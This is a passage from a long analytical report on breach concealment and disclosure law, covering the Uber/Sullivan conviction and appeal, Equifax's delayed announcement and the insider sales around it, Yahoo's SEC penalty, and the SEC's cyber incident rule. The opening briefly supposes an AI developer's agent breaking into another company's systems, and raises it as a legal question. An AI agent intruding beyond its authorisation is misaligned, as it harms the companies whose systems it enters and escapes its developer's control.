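The last element of misprision, an act of concealment, matters most to anyone deciding what to do about a breach. An executive who learns of a hack and says nothing has not committed this crime, but Sullivan was exposed to it because he arranged a payment and a contract.

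Misprision also requires an underlying felony. The hacking law in Sullivan's case covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. If an AI developer's agent breaks into another company's systems, it is unclear whether anyone has intentionally accessed them. A developer that hid such a break-in might therefore not commit misprision, even if it paid for silence. Obstruction seems the more likely charge, but only if a federal agency already had a proceeding open.

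### Sullivan's appeal

Sullivan's most technical argument, which also got further than his others, was that Orrick should have told the jury to look for a "nexus", or link, between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. The Supreme Court had required such a link under a related law in *United States v. Aguilar* (1995). Aguilar had lied to an FBI agent who might or might not testify before a grand jury, and the Court held that this was too remote to count as obstructing the grand jury. Conduct had to have the "natural and probable effect" of interfering with the proceeding. Sullivan's lawyers argued that running a bug bounty was everyday work, and that its effect on the FTC was as uncertain as the effect of Aguilar's lie on the grand jury.

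McKeown answered that the jury instructions already implied a link, because the case involved only one proceeding, nobody disputed that Sullivan knew about it, and the jury had to find that he meant to impede it. She added that a rational jury could have found a link on the evidence. This seems right on the facts, since Sullivan's team had compared the breach with his testimony while deciding what to do.

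The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in 2006 that this crime needed no separate jury instruction about a link. During Sullivan's appeal, the government changed its position and agreed that the crime requires such a link, but maintained that the existing instructions had conveyed this.

McKeown's court first ruled in March 2025. In November it issued an amended opinion and refused to rehear the case. Sullivan then asked the Supreme Court to take it, arguing that the appeals courts in New York and Chicago require a link while those in San Francisco and Cincinnati do not. Sauer, Duva and Laing replied for the government in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026) that a further instruction would have made no difference because the evidence of a link was overwhelming. The Court denied the petition, No. 25-1082, without comment on 29 June 2026 (U.S.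 Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026). The conviction stands, but the appeals courts still disagree. Sauer and colleagues expect that trial judges may now give juries a more specific instruction where appropriate.

Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to disclose anything to the FTC. McKeown answered with an earlier case in which a man with no duty to file campaign-finance reports was still guilty of causing a campaign to file false ones. Orrick had gone further in the trial court. He thought prosecutors did not need to prove a duty at all, because Congress defined "corruptly" to include withholding information and did not mention a duty. Even under McKeown's narrower reasoning, an employee who stops a company from answering a regulator honestly can go to prison, whether or not the job includes dealing with the regulator.

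Against the misprision charge, Sullivan argued that the nondisclosure agreement had authorised the hackers after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. McKeown held that a person must have permission at the moment of access. If companies could grant it later, she wrote, hackers could steal data and demand both a ransom and retroactive immunity. The same rule would endanger honest researchers, since a company that could grant permission retroactively could also withdraw it retroactively. She did not decide whether a bounty programme can give researchers valid permission in advance.

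Sullivan's fallback argument was that he had believed the agreement legalised what the hackers had done, as Clark had advised. This argument is more sympathetic, because Clark was a lawyer and thought that Uber had met his conditions. But McKeown reasoned that an agreement meant to legalise the hackers' actions would have described them accurately, and this one left out the download. Sullivan's later description of the hackers as "unauthorized" also suggested that he had never believed the agreement had this effect.

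### The sentence and the people not charged

In May 2023 Orrick sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. Prosecutors had asked for 15 months in prison. Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023) reported that Orrick told Sullivan he was getting a break because the case was "such an unusual one-off". Orrick warned that in a similar future case, even a defendant with "the character of Pope Francis" would go to prison.

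Sullivan's lawyers read other remarks Orrick made at the hearing as a rejection of the prosecution's whole theory. He called the payment and the agreement "part of the ability to solve the problem". The government answered that he was only observing that the effort had worked. The defence's reading is hard to accept because Orrick also said at the hearing that anyone who thought the case was about judgment calls did not understand what had happened.

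Prosecutors charged no other Uber executive. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, about 30 other employees knew of the incident as it unfolded, including Kalanick and two in-house lawyers, one of whom managed the FTC matter. The U.S. Attorney's Office said Sullivan never mentioned the breach to the lawyers handling the FTC's inquiry. Both statements could be true if the lawyer managing the FTC matter heard about the breach from someone else.

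Sullivan's lawyers say that Kalanick approved the deal. The Record reported that Orrick called Kalanick "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan". Atkins (2023), in *Ex-Uber Exec Gets Probation For Obstructing 2016 Hack*, wrote that Orrick wondered aloud why prosecutors had not charged Kalanick. The evidence in Orrick's order suggests one possible reason. It shows that Sullivan testified to the FTC, compared the breach with his testimony and edited the false agreement. An obstruction case against Kalanick would have needed similar proof that he had the FTC in mind when he approved the payment. Clark helped design the bounty theory, but prosecutors used him as a witness, and his account of Sullivan's instructions became central to the case.

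### Whether personal liability brings earlier reports

Before the sentencing, Orrick received 186 letters. Fifty came from chief information security officers who warned that any time in custody would have a "chilling effect" on their industry, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. Many in the field thought Uber had scapegoated Sullivan for decisions that Kalanick and Clark had tacitly approved. Orrick inferred from some of the letters that their writers feared making the same choice as Sullivan. He and the prosecutor replied that the case concerned obstruction and concealment, not the hard decisions that security chiefs make during a breach.

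Although others in the profession objected, Avishai Avivi, SafeBreach's security chief, told Tech Newsday that the sentence was "well balanced and appropriate" given the verdict. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Ex-Uber CSO Joseph Sullivan Sentenced to Probation* (2023), called the conviction a strong warning to corporate officers.

Sullivan's conviction may discourage staff from writing things down. The prosecution relied heavily on Uber's own records, including the incident log, the edits to the agreement and Sullivan's email to Khosrowshahi. A security chief who studied the trial might well decide to discuss a breach by phone instead of in writing. But some of GM's staff were already avoiding notes years before the trial, and removing personal criminal liability would not end that habit.

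Liability also gives security chiefs a reason to keep records. Sullivan would have been in a far stronger position if he had sent the general counsel a full written account of the breach in November 2016. A security chief who doubts the chief executive's support now has a personal motive to send one. Doing so would inform the company's lawyers sooner, though not necessarily a regulator or the people whose data was stolen.

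A more serious worry is that staff may avoid finding out about breaches. Both of Sullivan's crimes required knowledge, and misprision also required an active step to conceal the crime. Someone who never investigates a breach therefore faces much less legal risk than someone who investigates and then hides it. Personal liability could lead companies to disclose known breaches sooner but take longer to detect or recognise them.

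There is little evidence on any of this. The letters to Orrick were predictions by people with a stake in the outcome, and were meant to win leniency. Sullivan told the court that he "should have fought for transparency" and had done so ever since, but as a defendant awaiting sentence he had an incentive to say this. Neither side offered figures on whether companies reported breaches faster or slower after the conviction.

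The threat of prosecution probably works best on someone in Sullivan's position, who knows about both the breach and the regulator's questions and can still report the breach before trying to hide it. It works less well on a chief executive. Kalanick had more power than Sullivan to order disclosure, but he faced no charge.

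## Equifax and Yahoo: how long companies waited to announce breaches

Equifax called the FBI four days after it found intruders in its systems in July 2017, whereas Uber told no federal authority about its hackers for a year. But Equifax did not tell the public until 7 September, 40 days after the discovery. The hackers had taken personal data, including names, Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses, on about 145.5 million Americans, nearly half the population.

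Equifax, a credit bureau, collects records of people's debts and payments and sells reports on them to lenders and others. The people in its files had not chosen to deal with it and could not take their business elsewhere. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, gives a detailed account of the breach. The auditors relied largely on what Equifax and its security consultant told them, and did not test Equifax's security controls themselves.

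### A missed repair

On 8 March 2017 a team in the Department of Homeland Security published a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, a common tool for building web applications. The flaw let an attacker run commands on a company's server. Equifax's policy was to repair critical flaws within 48 hours, and its security team emailed the warning to staff the next day. But Equifax officials told GAO that the mailing list was out of date, so the people who should have made the repair never received the email. In testimony published in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Examining the Equifax Data Breach* (2018), Richard Smith, then chief executive, instead blamed a single employee for failing to pass the warning on.

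The unrepaired server ran Equifax's dispute portal, a website where people upload documents to challenge errors in their credit reports. Hackers found the flaw there on 10 March, broke in and confirmed that they could run commands, but took no data. Five days later Equifax scanned its network for the flaw and missed it.

The theft began on 13 May. The attackers found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them into 48 databases unrelated to the portal, and they ran about 9,000 queries for personal data. Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic, but one of its digital certificates had expired about ten months before the breach, so the device let encrypted traffic through without inspecting it. On 29 July an administrator replaced the certificate, which restarted the inspection and revealed signs of the intruders.

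All this looks like avoidable neglect. Nothing in GAO's account suggests that anyone knew the portal was vulnerable and left it that way, and Experian, a rival credit bureau, told Representative Carolyn Maloney that it had repaired the same flaw immediately.

### What happened in the 40 days

The dates below come from GAO, Smith's testimony in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Oversight of the Equifax Data Breach* (2019), and Equifax's *Report of the Special Committee* (2017), an internal review of executives' share sales.

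| Date in 2017 | Days since discovery | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | 0 | Staff detect the intrusion |
| 30 July | 1 | Staff take the dispute portal offline |
| 31 July | 2 | Smith and the general counsel learn of "suspicious activity" |
| 2 August | 4 | Equifax tells the FBI and hires outside investigators and lawyers |
| 15 August | 17 | Smith first asks for a briefing; the legal department bars staff who know of the breach from trading |
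| 17 August | 19 | Smith meets the outside experts |
| 22 August | 24 | Smith tells the board's lead director; senior executives get the details |
| 24 August | 26 | The full board gets its first briefing |
| 7 September | 40 | Equifax tells the public |

Equifax took about 11 weeks to detect the theft, which began in May. How long it took to recognise the scale of the breach depends on whose understanding counts. Smith said that Equifax grasped the scale only around 24 August, 26 days after detecting the breach and 14 days before telling the public.

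The trading ban suggests that Equifax recognised the importance of the breach earlier, by 15 August. Its policy forbids employees to trade while they hold important information that the public lacks, so its lawyers apparently thought by then that the breach could move the share price. If so, Equifax took 17 days to recognise the breach's importance and another 23 to tell the public.

Smith repeatedly told Congress that on 31 July Equifax knew of suspicious activity, not of a breach. But by his own account, staff had told him that data was moving out of the dispute portal. People used the portal to upload documents about their credit, so the obvious concern was personal data. Smith waited two weeks to ask for a briefing. Equifax had hired investigators by 2 August, so describing the incident as suspicious activity did not slow the technical work. But it may help explain why Smith, who also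 chaired the board, did not tell the other directors until 22 August.

### Equifax's reasons for waiting

Smith said Equifax needed time to find out what the hackers had taken and to set up a website and call centres for the people affected. Mandiant, the security firm investigating the breach, had also warned that an announcement would attract more attacks. Smith said the FBI "did not necessarily dictate" what Equifax told the public, and he did not claim that it had asked for a delay.

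To find out what data had been taken, the investigators had to reconstruct the attackers' queries from system logs and see which ones had returned personal data. But Equifax announced the breach on 7 September without waiting for a final count. It first gave a figure of about 143 million people, then added 2.5 million in early October, when the investigation ended. Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer asked why it had not issued a general warning on 24 August that millions of people might be affected. Smith answered that the facts were still "fluid", but this was also true when Equifax announced the breach two weeks later.

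Building the website and call centres can explain only the last two weeks of the delay, because Equifax did not start on its plan for consumers until 24 or 25 August. It did need to prepare, since the site received 420 million visits in just over three weeks. Equifax arranged for 1,500 temporary call-centre workers but was still unprepared, according to SecurityWeek. The phone lines and website were overwhelmed, and a hurricane closed two of the larger call centres. Equifax's Twitter account directed people to a fake website. The company also at first required people to accept private arbitration of disputes if they wanted its free credit monitoring. If Equifax had begun planning on 2 August, when it called in outside experts, it could have had three more weeks to prepare or announced the breach sooner.

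The risk of further attacks is a better reason for a short delay. The intruders had got into dozens of databases, and Equifax needed to close other weaknesses before an announcement drew attention to it. Smith said much of the work between 24 August and 7 September went into this.

None of these reasons explains why Equifax gave no advance warning to Experian and TransUnion, the other two large bureaus. People worried about identity theft can freeze their credit files, which stops lenders from opening new accounts in their names. A freeze at only one bureau is "almost useless", in Representative Frank Pallone's words, so people needed all three to be ready. Equifax could have told the other bureaus in confidence without first building a public website, although telling more people would have made a leak more likely.

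Equifax also had a political interest in staying quiet. Representative Jan Schakowsky said that between discovering the breach and announcing it, the company lobbied for a bill to protect credit bureaus from class-action lawsuits. A House committee held a hearing on the bill the day Equifax announced the breach. There is no evidence that Equifax timed its announcement around the bill, but for weeks it asked legislators to limit its liability without telling them about the breach, which was likely to lead to the largest claim it would face.

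### Trading on the secret

While a company withholds bad news, its shares trade for more than they would if investors knew. An employee who knows can sell at the higher price, and the buyer takes the loss when the news comes out. Insider-trading law forbids such sales, but the opportunity remains until the news is public.

Jun Ying was chief information officer of one of Equifax's US divisions and a possible successor to the company's global technology chief. On Friday 25 August, colleagues told him that Equifax was responding to a "VERY large breach opportunity" at an unnamed company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Equifax executive engaged in insider trading after massive data breach* (2018). He worked out that Equifax itself had been breached and texted a co-worker, "We may be the one breached."

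On Monday Ying searched the web for how a 2015 breach had affected Experian's share price. Later that morning he exercised all his stock options and sold the resulting 6,815 shares for more than $950,000, according to the Justice Department's *Former Equifax employee sentenced for insider trading*. By selling before the announcement he avoided a loss of about $117,000, or $17 a share, which the buyers bore instead. Equifax offered him the global job a week after it announced the breach.

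Ying pleaded guilty in 2019 and received four months in prison and a $55,000 fine. A civil judgment also barred him for ten years from serving as an officer or director of any public company, the law firm Willkie (2019) reported.

Sudhakar Bonthu, a software manager, was helping build the website for the breach's victims. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces US investor-protection law, Equifax told him the site was for an unnamed potential client. But Bonthu knew the breach exposed about 100 million people's data, including Social Security numbers, and few companies hold such data on so many people. On 1 September he bought 86 put options on Equifax shares, contracts that gain value when the share price falls. He made more than $75,000 and received eight months of home confinement, according to the Justice Department.

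Ying and Bonthu both discovered the breach because Equifax needed their help responding to it. A company that prepares a large response before announcing a breach has to involve more people, each of whom could profit from what they learn. Equifax tried to limit this risk with a cover story, which may have made its trading ban less effective. The ban of 15 August applied to staff the company had identified as knowing about the breach, and Ying and Bonthu were not supposed to know. Banning all employees from trading would have covered them, but it would also have alerted the whole company that something was wrong.

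Congress was angriest about share sales by more senior people, four executives who sold on 1 and 2 August, within days of the discovery. The Associated Press' *Equifax says executives didn't commit insider trading* (2017) put the sales at $1.8 million. Three independent directors investigated with the help of an outside law firm. After 62 interviews and a review of more than 55,000 documents, they concluded that none of the four had known about the incident when he sold.

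| Executive | Asked permission to sell | Sold | First heard of a security problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Gamble, chief financial officer | 31 July | 1 August | 10 August |
| Trey Loughran, division president | 28 July | 1 August | 13 August |
| Rudy Ploder, division president | 1 August | 2 August | 22 August |
| Douglas Brandberg, head of investor relations | 1 August | 2 August | About 14 August |

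Equifax's own directors ran this review, but some of its evidence is hard to dismiss. Loughran asked to sell the day before anyone at Equifax had noticed the intrusion. Gamble sold about 13% of his shares, Loughran 9% and Ploder 4%, while Ying, who did know about the breach, exercised all his options.

The legal department's conduct is more open to criticism. It approved the four sales on 31 July and 1 August, and the general counsel, John Kelley, heard of the suspicious activity on 31 July. Schakowsky said Kelley had also heard that personal information might be involved, which Smith did not confirm. The directors found that neither Kelley nor the official who cleared trades had reason to think the four sellers knew about the incident. That supports the finding that the sellers did nothing wrong, but the legal department could still have stopped all executives from trading until it knew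 how serious the incident was. It did not stop even those who knew about the incident from trading until 15 August.

### What the breach cost Equifax

Equifax's shares fell nearly 14% after the announcement, which took about $2.35 billion off its market value. They fell by as much as 37% over the following days and on 3 November were still down about 24%, according to the technology magazine CIO. Investors were also reacting to the theft, the likely lawsuits and the poor response, so these figures do not measure the effect of the 40-day wait alone.

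Some of Equifax's customers responded to how it handled notification. GAO found that the Internal Revenue Service, the Social Security Administration and the Postal Service, which all used Equifax to verify people's identities, changed their contracts with the company after the breach, including the terms on how it must notify them of future breaches. One of Equifax's contracts with the Internal Revenue Service ended. A large customer can therefore set its own reporting deadline by contract, but the 145.5 million people whose data was stolen could not.

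Regulators in eight states reached an agreement with Equifax that required better security but no admission of wrongdoing. A year after Equifax announced the breach, CBS News reported that no federal agency had taken any public enforcement action. The company later settled with federal and state authorities. It was never likely to be able to compensate everyone fully if identity theft became widespread, because its total assets of about $6.6 billion came to roughly $45 for each person affected. Richard Smith, the chief executive, left in September 2017. He gave up his bonus for that year but kept a pension worth $18 million. His bonus had been about $3 million in each of the previous two years.

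### Yahoo's silence in its reports to investors

Yahoo detected its breach much faster than Equifax did but took far longer to announce it. Within days of an intrusion in December 2014, Yahoo's security team knew that Russian hackers had stolen what the team called the company's "crown jewels": usernames, email addresses, phone numbers, birth dates, encrypted passwords and security questions for hundreds of millions of accounts. The SEC (2018) found that members of senior management and the legal department received reports of the theft, but that Yahoo did not properly investigate it or adequately consider whether to tell investors.

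Yahoo detected the breach within a few days, and its security team understood the seriousness almost immediately. The company then waited nearly two years to tell investors, according to NYU Law's summary of the case, or more than two years, according to the SEC's announcement. It disclosed the breach in 2016, while it was completing the sale of its main business to Verizon.

In the meantime, Yahoo filed several quarterly and annual reports. In them it warned that a data breach could lead to lawsuits, lost revenue and a damaged reputation, but did not say that a huge one had already happened, according to Manatt's *SEC Hits Yahoo With $35M Fine*. An investor who read the reports would have thought the danger was still hypothetical. Yahoo also kept the breach from its auditors and outside lawyers, who might have objected to the reports' wording.

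These reports put Yahoo closer to concealment than Equifax. Yahoo chose to discuss data breaches with investors, but its statements were misleading because they left out its own breach, and it repeated the omission in report after report. Equifax called the FBI within four days, investigated and announced the breach itself. The main complaint against Equifax is that it took too long, not that it misled investors or regulators.

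The evidence against Yahoo is weaker than the evidence against Uber's Joseph Sullivan. The SEC found that Yahoo failed to investigate and to ask the right questions, which could be neglect rather than concealment, and Yahoo neither admitted nor denied the findings. No Yahoo document comparable to Uber's false nondisclosure agreement has emerged. But concealment does not require an elaborate plan, and senior people at Yahoo knew of a theft that the company should have disclosed in its reports to investors.

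Steven Peikin, then co-director of enforcement at the SEC, said the agency does not "second-guess good faith exercises of judgment" about disclosing cyber incidents, but that Yahoo's response was bad enough to justify action. That standard gives some protection to a company that spends several weeks investigating, but very little to one that stops looking into a known theft.

Yahoo paid a $35 million penalty in 2018, in the SEC's first case against a public company over breach notification. It had already agreed to pay $80 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit, according to Davis Polk's *With $35 Million Fine, SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure Can Result in Enforcement*. Verizon also cut its price for the business to $4.48 billion, according to Boing Boing (2018). The SEC's penalty was less than 1% of that price. Altaba, which was what remained of Yahoo after the sale, paid the penalty,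 so the cost fell on shareholders, some of whom were probably investors Yahoo had misled.

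## The SEC's four-business-day rule for cyber incidents

The SEC penalised Yahoo for misleading reports. No SEC rule then mentioned cyber incidents, so the commission could not have penalised the company for missing a reporting deadline. Its staff had said in 2011 that general disclosure duties might cover such incidents, and the commission expanded that guidance in 2018. Companies followed it unevenly, and the SEC (2023) concluded that many incidents were still going unreported.

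On 26 July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring public companies to disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Companies disclose it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form they use to tell investors about important events between regular reports. According to the legal blog Cooley PubCo (2023), Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said that the loss of millions of files may be material to investors, just as the loss of a factory in a fire may be. The requirement took effect on 18 December 2023.

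### What a company must report, and when

*§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event, or a series of related ones, on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. The term therefore covers stolen data, altered records and an attack that shuts down a website. It also covers events on systems that the company uses but does not own, such as a supplier's servers. The later section on AI developers' legal duties discusses whether it covers a break-in by a developer's own AI agent.

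A company has to file only if the incident is material. Under a test from older Supreme Court cases on securities law, an incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would think it important to an investment decision, or if it would significantly change the "total mix" of information available. The SEC refused to set a dollar threshold, because a breach can badly damage a company's reputation before anyone can put a figure on the harm. It also told companies to resolve doubts in investors' favour.

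The four-business-day deadline starts when a company decides that an incident is material, so a company could delay disclosure by delaying that decision. The SEC therefore also requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering an incident. It had first proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable", but companies objected that this would push them to judge an incident before they understood it.

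The SEC gave examples of unreasonable delay. A board committee may not postpone its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to gather its members. A company may not extend its internal deadlines for assessing incidents to delay a decision about an ongoing one. It also may not wait for a complete investigation if it already knows enough to decide. The SEC thought a company would probably know enough when intruders reach its "crown jewels", the term Yahoo's security team had used for the data stolen from Yahoo.

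The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company. If the company doesn't yet know some of this, it must say so and amend the filing later. The company can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response.

Companies cannot use an ongoing internal or police investigation as a reason to postpone a filing. The main exception requires the US Attorney General to tell the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can delay a filing by up to 30 days, then by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a further 60 days, but only for national security. Any longer delay requires an SEC order. Telecoms companies have a separate exception that allows a shorter delay, to fit another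 agency's rules.

The table follows a company that finds an intruder in its systems on Wednesday 2 September 2026 and decides 20 days later that the incident is material.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 September 2026 | The company finds the intrusion |
| 20 | 22 September 2026 | It decides that the incident is material |
| 26 | 28 September 2026 | Last day to file under Item 1.05 |
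| 146 | 26 January 2027 | Last day to file if the Attorney General grants every delay |

The company takes 20 days to determine that the incident is material and another six, including a weekend, to tell investors. If it spent those 20 days working out what the intruder had reached, it has fully complied with the rule.

Now suppose that by 8 September, day 6, the company knew that the intruder had copied its main customer database, but the committee's chair put off the meeting until day 20. If the committee had decided on day 6, the filing would have been due on 14 September. Investors learned of the breach two weeks later than that, although the company still filed within four business days of its decision. To penalise the company, the SEC would have to prove that the delay in deciding was unreasonable, and the evidence would be in the company's own emails and calendars.

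### What the rule does not punish

The rule does not limit how long a company can take to detect an incident. A company that misses an intruder for two years does not have to file until it discovers the intrusion, and the rule gives it no incentive to look harder.

The rule is also lenient towards a company that has always been slow to recognise material incidents. The SEC's examples mostly compare a company with its own normal practice, and the SEC said that following normal practices and disclosure procedures would be enough to show good faith. A company that adopts a slow process before any incident is therefore better placed than one that slows its process during an incident. The SEC can still challenge the process itself as inadequate under separate rules on internal controls.

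The penalties for filing late are mild. A company that files late under Item 1.05 does not lose its right to use Form S-3, a short form for selling new securities. The SEC also added Item 1.05 to the list of items with a limited safe harbour from its main anti-fraud rule, because managers have to judge materiality quickly. False statements in a filing are more dangerous for a company because investors can sue over them, so a cautious lawyer might worry more about accuracy than about the deadline.

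Item 1.05 also doesn't help most of the people whose data was stolen. The filing it requires covers the consequences for the company, and other laws govern notice to customers and patients. A large company may not have to tell investors about a breach that seriously harms a few thousand people.

Equifax's 2017 breach shows how much depends on when a company decides that an incident is material. If Equifax had decided on 15 August, when it imposed the trading ban, its filing would have been due on 21 August. If it had decided on 24 August, when, according to its chief executive, it grasped the scale of the breach, the filing would have been due on 30 August. Either way, investors would have known at least a week before Equifax's announcement. Only the earlier deadline would have prevented Jun Ying from selling his shares before the news was public, as he did on 28 August.

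Some commenters asked the SEC to ban insiders from trading while a company decides whether an incident is material. The SEC declined, partly because the law already forbids trading on secret information and partly because it thought the period between a material incident and its disclosure would be short. The second reason is weak, because the four-business-day deadline starts only when the company decides the incident is material, and that decision has no fixed deadline.

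### What companies have filed

At first, companies reported incidents quickly and often. Eleven filed under Item 1.05 in the rule's first 100 days, and the law firm Debevoise (2024) found that they were disclosing incidents before analysing the financial impact. Some said they had not yet decided whether the incident was material, and others said it was not.

In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that oversees company filings, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged to be material. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024) suggested disclosing undecided or immaterial incidents under a different item, such as Item 8.01, which companies use for voluntary disclosures. Gerding noted that a company that files there before deciding whether an incident is material must still decide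 without unreasonable delay.

Companies followed the advice. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed a new incident since April 2024, of which 26 used Item 8.01 and 15 used Item 1.05. The voluntary Item 8.01 filings were considerably shorter and usually described the incident only in general terms, so investors may have received less detail after the change.

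Six of the 15 companies that used Item 1.05 specified a material impact on their finances or results. None had done so before April 2024. But Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, found no company that later confirmed a material impact in an amended filing. In their amendments, companies said either that there was no material impact or that one was reasonably unlikely.

This could mean that frightened companies were reporting trivial incidents, or that they were right to report before knowing the cost. According to Debevoise (2025), under Gerding's statement a company can judge an incident material before it knows the full impact, and should then file and amend the filing later. Harm to customer relationships or the prospect of an investigation may justify the first filing even if the cost turns out to be small.

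Share prices suggest that investors cared about many of these filings. EdgarTools, a data vendor, had collected 71 filings under Item 1.05 by mid-2026 and tracked share prices after 61 of them. The price fell over the next five trading days in 41 cases, compared with about 30 expected by chance. The median change was a 2.4% fall. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures*, also found that prices fell on average, and by more at smaller companies. These drops are small compared with Equifax's, and a typical large company could probably absorb one without much trouble.

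It is harder to judge whether companies file on time, because only 12 of the 71 filings gave the date on which the company decided the incident was material. Nine of those 12 (75%) met the deadline. Outsiders cannot check the other 59. The nine may not be typical, since a company that is about to file late has little reason to volunteer the date.

The time from detection to filing is also hard to establish. The SEC's proposed rule would have explicitly required the date of discovery, but the final rule requires only the material aspects of the incident's "timing". Even a filing that gives the discovery date does not show how long the company took to decide whether the incident was material unless it also gives the date of that decision. Debevoise's early finding suggests that the first companies to file quickly recognised their incidents, but it does not show how long other companies took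 to decide that they had nothing to file.

### Enforcement and the SolarWinds cases

The SEC's best-known cyber cases arose from an intrusion discovered in 2020, in which hackers hid malicious code in network-management software made by SolarWinds and used it to enter customers' systems. In October 2024 the SEC brought proceedings against several of those customers over what they had told investors. Two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected that the SEC should treat hacked companies as "victims of a crime, rather than perpetrators of one".

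The two dissenters' view gained support in 2025, when Republican appointees became a majority on the commission. On 20 November that year, the SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds itself, which it had accused of misleading investors about its security. The commission had also set up a cyber unit in February, which, according to the law firm DLA Piper, is meant to combat cyber-related misconduct and protect ordinary investors from bad actors in emerging technologies.

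Some other settlements from 2024 dealt with how staff passed on warnings. R.R. Donnelley, a business communications company, paid $2.1 million over a 2021 attack, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules*. The SEC alleged that the company had put too few resources into checking security alerts and had not told its outside monitoring service when to escalate them. The SEC could bring a similar case against a company whose normal process is too slow, since the alleged fault was in the process.

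All these attacks happened before December 2023, so the cases did not test the four-business-day deadline or the meaning of "unreasonable delay". The SEC relied on broader rules that prohibit misleading investors and require companies to maintain internal controls, and those rules would still apply if Item 1.05 were repealed. But a company deciding in late 2026 whether to file has good reason to think the SEC is less likely to pursue it than it would have been two years earlier.

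### The case for repeal

Peirce and Uyeda voted against adopting the rule in 2023. Peirce thought it exceeded the SEC's authority and would help criminals, and Uyeda thought it gave cyber risk more prominence than other risks that might matter more to investors. That November, two members of Congress introduced a resolution to overturn the rule, but the resolution failed.

Five banking and securities associations, including the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), petitioned the SEC on 22 May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05. They repeated the request in April 2026 in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026).

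Critics of the rule mainly object that a company may have to announce an attack while it is still going on. An announcement can alert the intruders that the company has found them and attract other attackers to the same weakness. Lawyers and executives also have to work on the filing while the company is trying to contain the attack.

The SEC had heard this objection in 2022 and accepted that some risk would remain. It answered that a filing need not include details an attacker could use, and that some companies already announced incidents voluntarily. It also cited a 2018 study by Li, No and Wang, which found no evidence that cyber disclosures helped hackers plan attacks. The commission admitted that the research it cited concerned voluntary disclosure and the 2011 guidance, so the results might not apply to a mandatory rule. The study also provides little evidence on the harder case of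 a company that has to report an intruder who is still in its systems.

In most cases a company has more than four business days from discovery, because the deadline runs from when it decides the incident is material. The SEC expected few companies to file less than a week after discovery. That weakens the claim that the deadline leaves no time to respond. But a company may decide early when the attack is obviously serious, which is also when it most needs its staff for other work.

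The associations also say that public filings undercut confidential reports. Banks already face at least ten federal requirements to report cyber incidents confidentially. Congress added another in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which will require companies in critical sectors to report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA can then warn other likely victims. The associations argue that a public filing gives CISA less time to warn them before the attackers learn they have been detected.

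The SEC replied that a confidential report helps the government respond to an attack but does not inform investors who are about to buy the company's shares. Warning others does not start the four-business-day period, so a company can alert the government and its competitors as soon as it finds an incident, provided that it does not delay its own decision on materiality. The two duties therefore conflict only when disclosure itself would do serious harm, which is the situation the Attorney General's power is meant for.

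The associations consider that power too narrow and too slow. A company has to contact the FBI or another agency promptly and explain an incident it barely understands, and the Justice Department has to decide within days. A government shutdown could make this harder. Most state breach laws let law enforcement delay a notice more easily. These are good reasons to simplify the exception, but not to remove the deadline when nobody in government wants a delay.

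According to the associations, ransomware gangs also use the rule, threatening to report victims to the SEC if they do not pay. The threat is weak against a company that has already filed, which gives other companies another reason to file promptly. It is harder to dismiss while a company is still working out whether it must file, because the company has done nothing wrong but would still rather avoid an inquiry.

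Another complaint is that early filings commit companies to statements that may turn out to be wrong, and that shareholders' lawyers can then use those statements in court and insurers can use them to refuse a claim. The associations asked the SEC, if it keeps the rule, to at least confirm that predictions about an incident have the same legal protection as other forward-looking statements. That change would address much of the complaint without repealing the rule.

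The associations also treat the move to Item 8.01 as proof that companies will disclose incidents without being forced to. By their count, companies have made about 50 voluntary cyber filings since Gerding's statement, while Item 1.05 filings more than halved in 2025. EdgarTools instead describes a steady two or three incidents a month under Item 1.05 after early 2024, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The figures are weak evidence for the associations' conclusion because Gerding had just told companies to use Item 8.01 for incidents that were immaterial or whose materiality they had not yet determined, and a mandatory rule was still in force when they filed.

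### The investors' side

Investors argued for the rule mainly while the SEC was writing it. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee supported the incident filings and suggested that companies also disclose the key factors behind their materiality decisions. Other supporters said that existing disclosure was inadequate, and one expected faster disclosure to reduce insider trading. Some wanted companies to disclose more, including the value of lost business.

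The SEC agreed that quarterly and annual reports were too slow for disclosing cyber incidents. Suppose two companies suffer similar attacks, and one decides its attack is material in the first week of a quarter while the other decides in the last week. Without Item 1.05, both could wait for the next quarterly report, and investors in the first company would trade for months at a price that didn't reflect the attack. The commission also thought that a delay beyond four business days would lead to more mispricing.

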